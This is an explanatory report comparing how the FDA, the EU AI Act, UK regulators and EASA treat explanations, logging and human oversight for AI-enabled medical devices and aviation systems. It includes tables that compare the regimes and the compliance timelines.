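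FDA's announcement of the paper lists its main subjects as risk assessment, premarket evaluation, monitoring, foundation models and AI agents. Explanation is not among them, but opacity comes up as a reason to change how FDA evaluates these products. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that FDA cites two studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for effective evaluation under the current system. Those studies propose testing competence instead, so FDA would authorise a device based on how it behaves.

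FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically or have clinicians review a sample of outputs. Lenz recalls that FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition in the same year partly because of the limits of postmarket monitoring, which would be at least as serious for software whose answers vary.

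In a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

Many generative products depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model built by another company. FDA suggests that developers of these models could voluntarily file information about them with the agency. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions, with the developer's permission. The file might include details that the developer would not share with its customers. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. FDA also asks how device makers could detect and respond to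 updates of the underlying model, since an update could change a medical product without any action by the company that sells it.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to regulate these products, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Whether FDA refuses devices that cannot explain themselves

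Ramnath and Narayanan argue in *If Your AI Can’t Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* that FDA already requires explanations in practice, calling algorithmic transparency "a pre-condition for approval". Their opening example is a hypothetical diagnostic product with 99% sensitivity that receives a deficiency letter (a request for missing information) because reviewers cannot tell what the model is doing. They say manufacturers increasingly report such letters, but they do not name a product that FDA refused for this reason.

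The claim is largely right if "explain" means describing the product. FDA expects makers to say what a device is for, how they built and tested it, and where it performs badly. Some FDA regulations also require a detailed description of the algorithm. Ramnath and Narayanan often use "explain" in this sense, and they write that makers do not have to expose the internal workings of their models. But they also tell makers to ask whether they can show FDA "exactly which inputs drove each output". That is a much stronger demand, and no maker of a deep network could meet it with certainty.

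FDA does not require every AI device to explain its output. In the survey of marketed products by McNamara and colleagues, having no explanation was more common than having any single type of explanation. FDA's rules also bar triage software from marking the image.

Ramnath and Narayanan also argue that several FDA and international documents together in effect create a standard of explainability. These include the 2021 principles for good machine-learning practice and the guidance on change control plans. But principles and guidance are not binding, and makers can follow much of this advice without explaining individual outputs. For example, a change control plan can specify the new training data and the test results a retrained network must achieve, even if nobody can interpret its weights.

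Reviewers may now ask more questions about how models work, as the paper claims, but outsiders cannot easily check because FDA does not normally publish deficiency letters or the 510(k) submissions it turns down. A letter rejecting an accurate, well-tested device solely because its maker could not explain individual outputs would be good evidence for the stronger claim.

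## What European, British and aviation regulators ask for

A European Union law will require makers of AI-enabled medical devices to ensure that users can interpret the output, but it will not apply to devices until August 2028. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. The EU's aviation regulator has drafted the most detailed requirements for explanations, though they are not yet binding.

### How the AI Act reaches medical devices

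The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers many industries, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from representatives of the member states, explains that a device counts as high-risk if the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it, and if a notified body has to assess the device. Nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment is therefore high-risk. Most class I devices are not high-risk, and neither is software that a hospital makes for its own use under the in-house exemption, even if the model is opaque.

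The AI Act applies on top of the Medical Device Regulation. A maker can put the evidence for both into a single technical file and follow the usual device assessment. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body may examine the files for only a representative sample of the maker's devices, and the Coordination Group confirms that this will continue under the AI Act. A notified body could therefore certify a range of products without reading what the maker wrote about explanations for each one.

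### Data and bias

Article 10 requires the data that makers use to train and test their models to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Makers must also look for biases that could endanger health, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

Representative data may still include too few patients from a subgroup for an audit, and Article 10 sets no minimum number. If 5% of a device's patients belong to a group, a representative test set with 1,000 diseased patients will include about 50 from that group.

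Auditors also need to know who belongs to each group, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about race, ethnicity and health. The AI Act originally allowed only makers of high-risk systems to process this information to find and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the Act, which extends the permission to organisations that use the systems. A hospital therefore has a clearer legal basis for checking a bleed detector's errors by ethnicity.

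The hospital may use the information only if other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. It must not pass the information to anyone else, and it must delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. Small hospitals therefore cannot use this permission to pool their patients' records, although they could presumably share totals. Deleting the information could make it harder to repeat the audit after a software update. Article 4a does not require hospitals to look for bias.

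### Logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and monitor it in use.

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that produced a match. The maker of a bleed detector could arguably comply by storing only the time and the alert, but an investigator would need the scan and the score to replay the case. Makers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an injured patient may take much longer to complain.

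The Coordination Group also expects logs to help manufacturers find biases that pre-sale tests missed. That would mean linking the logs to patients' characteristics and confirmed diagnoses, which Article 12 does not require.

### Interpreting an output

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, sets out the main transparency duty. Makers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or professional using the system, such as a hospital, not the patient.

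The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining an output, so a maker whose product has no such capability apparently has nothing to describe.

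The duty to make an output interpretable could mean that the hospital must be able to find out why the network flagged a scan, or only that it must know how much weight to give an alert. The words "where applicable" support the second reading, because they would make little sense if every system had to explain its outputs. Even under that reading, the hospital needs more than a sensitivity figure, because the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common bleeds are. At the error rates in JLK's test, about 84% of alerts would be correct in a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, but only 48% where 2% do.

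The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something overseers might take into account, but does not require makers to provide any.

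Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This awareness may not help much, since a warning about shortcuts made little difference to most groups in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. The Coordination Group notes that intervening can be dangerous, because stopping the software at a critical moment in highly autonomous surgery could put the patient at risk.

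A device maker that builds on another company's model may lack the information it needs to meet these duties. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. In the United States, the FDA has only suggested that developers of foundation models might file such information voluntarily.

### The joint guidance on explainability

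The Coordination Group interprets these articles more strictly than their wording suggests. It calls transparency and explainability "binding obligations" for high-risk devices and expects makers to ensure that deployers can understand the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour". In another answer, it expects deployers to understand how the system "reaches its outputs".

Taken literally, this is more than any maker of a deep network could guarantee. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the group notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the law. The guidance also does not recommend particular explanation methods or tests of their fidelity. A maker could therefore add an untested heatmap, which might mislead a radiologist even if it satisfied a reviewer.

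In one answer, the Coordination Group writes that makers have to validate transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy. A notified body could cite this to ask for evidence that a heatmap reflects what the network computes, or that clinicians reject more false alarms when they see the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues describe a joint questionnaire that Europe's notified bodies have for reviewing AI-enabled devices. A question there about whether explanations match what the network computes would reach many makers.

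### Whether patients can demand an explanation

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by certain decisions can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and if the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

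However, Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices normally count as high-risk under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. A patient whose bleed went undetected therefore generally cannot use Article 86 to ask the hospital why.

Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and some devices might fall under both Annex I and Annex III. The Coordination Group writes that "Annex I alone should prevail" in such cases, but it was answering a question about how to assess devices before sale. The 2026 amendment likewise settles only which assessment procedure to follow, so a patient could argue that the right to an explanation still applies. Even then, the hospital might satisfy that right by explaining that the software raised no alert and the scan waited in the ordinary queue, without explaining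 why the network gave the scan a low score.

The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it would not normally apply when a doctor makes the diagnosis. It might apply to software like LumineticsCore, which refers patients to a specialist without a clinician reading the images.

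In February 2025, in a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR right entitles people to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. The court said it might be sufficient to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

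The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
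| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For medical devices, the 2028 date applies to Articles 10, 12, 13 and 14. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the Article 86 right will be before December 2027.

Devices already on the market may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a device before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, a deadline that could cover many hospital products if public hospitals count as public authorities. The exemption could also discourage improvements, such as retraining a network to correct a bias,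 if retraining counts as a significant change.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, industry associations wanted the device regulations alone to govern AI-enabled devices, and the European Parliament proposed a change along these lines. The final text made that change only for machinery, so medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act. But the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or efficiency inside a larger device, unless its failure would endanger someone. This does not help the maker of a bleed detector, because the AI is the device itself.

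The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the Act's requirements can be limited because another law gives equal or better protection. The articles on data, logs, transparency and oversight are all eligible. Equivalents for some of them may be hard to find in the device regulations, which, according to the Coordination Group, do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

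A separate proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, could have a larger effect. It would revise the device regulations so that they become the main framework for AI-enabled devices and the AI Act applies only to a limited extent. If devices received the same treatment as machinery, most of the Act's duties would no longer apply to them directly. Lawmakers would have to write corresponding requirements into the device rules, and the wording on interpretation and logging could change. Parliament and the member states must agree on the revision before it becomes law.

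### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock and reform plans

Great Britain regulates AI-enabled devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no specific duty to explain a model's output. The regulator, the MHRA, has so far relied mainly on guidance. In 2024 it published transparency principles jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The three regulators advise makers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, so the maker of an opaque network can follow the advice without explaining any output.

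The MHRA also runs a test programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies work with regulators and the National Health Service (NHS) to find out what evidence a new kind of product needs. In December 2024 it announced five products for the pilot, including Philips software that drafts part of a radiology report and a Lenus Health model that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse. It announced a second group, of seven, in autumn 2025.

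Based on the pilot, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) recommends that makers of generative systems document the model as a whole and give a rationale for each output, so that others can trace and audit what the system does. This recommendation concerns what evidence to collect and does not establish that the rationales are faithful or help clinicians.

The British government is changing the law in stages. Stricter rules on monitoring and incident reporting took effect in June 2025. That September the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The agency also plans to move more software out of the lowest risk class, in which makers certify their own products. Independent reviewers could then question a maker's explanation, although the class change alone would not require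 the maker to provide one.

### Explanations in NHS clinical safety files

The NHS has its own safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a clinical safety case, which sets out why the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding evidence from explanation methods to these documents rather than creating new ones.

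The proposal has five checkpoints:

| Stage | Evidence to add |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Which inputs the model relies on overall, such as average SHAP values |
| Validation | Explanations of individual predictions, and counterfactual tests |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Risk control | Records connecting the findings to safety measures |
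| After release | Whether the explanations change over time |

Gigiu illustrates the process with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values suggest that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so the safety team records a possible bias in the hazard log. The developers add data and retrain the model, and the SHAP values then look more balanced. The LIME explanations now match what clinicians would expect, and the team adds them to the safety case.

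The example shows how a team would fill in the documents, but not that the new model is safer. Gigiu gives no figures for missed cases before and after the retraining. Both the original concern and the reassurance come from comparing explanations with medical expectations, which tests only whether the explanations are plausible. The team would still have to rerun the model with different lactate values and check the model's sensitivity in the patients the team was worried about.

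Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence, to be used alongside tests of performance and bias. Used this way, they could be valuable in the hazard log, where a suspicious pattern only has to prompt further tests. They are riskier in the safety case, where a plausible chart might persuade a reader that a hazard is under control. The same applies to the summaries of a language model's reasoning that Gigiu suggests including.

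Like tracking a model's inputs and scores, monitoring its explanations after release does not require confirmed diagnoses but can miss a loss of accuracy.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Because neural networks cannot meet the usual traceability rules for aircraft software, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance instead. The applicant provides evidence that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training process, and that the network will perform adequately on inputs it has not seen.

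For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the applicant first defines the operating conditions, such as approach angle, weather, time of day and runway type. It then shows that its data cover those conditions and have accurate labels, and that the test images are independent of the training images. After training, it measures the network's performance and its stability when the images change slightly. It must also repeat checks on the aircraft's hardware, because converting the network to run there can alter its outputs.

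This process restores some traceability. If the network misses a snow-covered runway at dusk, an investigator can check whether the operating conditions included snow at dusk, whether the dataset contained such images, and how the network performed on them.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation requires for critical functions. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is approximately:

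p ≈ 3/n

Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. For a catastrophic failure on a large airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours, which would require about three billion hours without a failure. An applicant can instead limit what the network is allowed to do, or add conventional software that checks its output.

EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by highlighting information or suggesting an action. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person and can make some decisions and take some actions themselves, while the person remains responsible. Level 3 systems act much more independently. The paper gives objectives only for levels 1 and 2, and does not cover networks that keep learning during operation.

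### Explanations for engineers, crews and investigators

EASA separates the explanations people need during development and after a flight from those the crew needs during the flight. The applicant has to identify who needs an explanation, why they need it and which method will provide it. An engineer checking whether a model has learned shortcuts might use a saliency map and then edit the images, but this would be far too slow for a pilot on approach.

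EASA expects explanations for the crew to be clear, timely and suitably detailed. Software that recommends diverting to another airport might show that the destination's weather has fallen below limits, and provide the fuel calculation on request. The pilot should be able to judge from the explanation whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA also expects the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid, which is closer to a fidelity requirement than anything in the AI Act, but it leaves the applicant considerable freedom in how to show this.

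The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which the applicant tested it and whether its outputs are within expected limits, and it should indicate its confidence. The recorder should store these results, along with the other data investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and how the crew responded. Investigators could then learn that the network was operating in fog that its training data did not cover, although they could not learn from these records why it gave a particular output. A medical device log that met only the general wording of Article 12 might not contain enough information to tell whether the device was operating in conditions missing from its training data.

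These objectives are not yet legally binding. The AI Act leaves aviation to its own safety rules, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes them. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to more parts of aviation law. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal, which turns much of the concept paper into draft specifications and guidance, and invited comments until February 2026. A second proposal is meant to adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

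The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It describes a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. Their committees started work in 2019, and the standard was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Once finished, it could give companies a recognised way to demonstrate learning assurance.

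### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Is an explanation required? | Who receives it? | Who tests its fidelity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | No, although software must let clinicians review the basis of its advice to be exempt from device rules | Clinicians | The maker, if it includes an explanation; FDA's draft recommends "appropriate testing" |
| EU, medical devices | From August 2028, users must be able to interpret the output; a reason for each output is probably not required | The hospital and its staff | No specific test; the maker validates the device and a notified body may review the evidence |
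| UK, medical devices | No | Clinicians, if the maker provides one | No specific test |
| EASA, draft rules | Yes, where the applicant identifies a need | Engineers, crew and investigators | The applicant, with EASA reviewing the evidence |

The medical rules mainly cover what clinicians and hospitals see. EASA's approach also covers the people who look for faults before approval and after an accident, when they have time to alter inputs, repeat runs and test a suspected cause. Device makers can already use explanations to look for faults this way, but none of the three medical regulators requires them to report the results.

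Under all four regimes, the company is mainly responsible for testing its explanations. None requires an independent laboratory to check that an explanation depends on what the model computes, for example by scrambling the network's weights or planting a shortcut. A reviewer may ask for such tests, but there is no agreed method or pass mark, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same heatmap.
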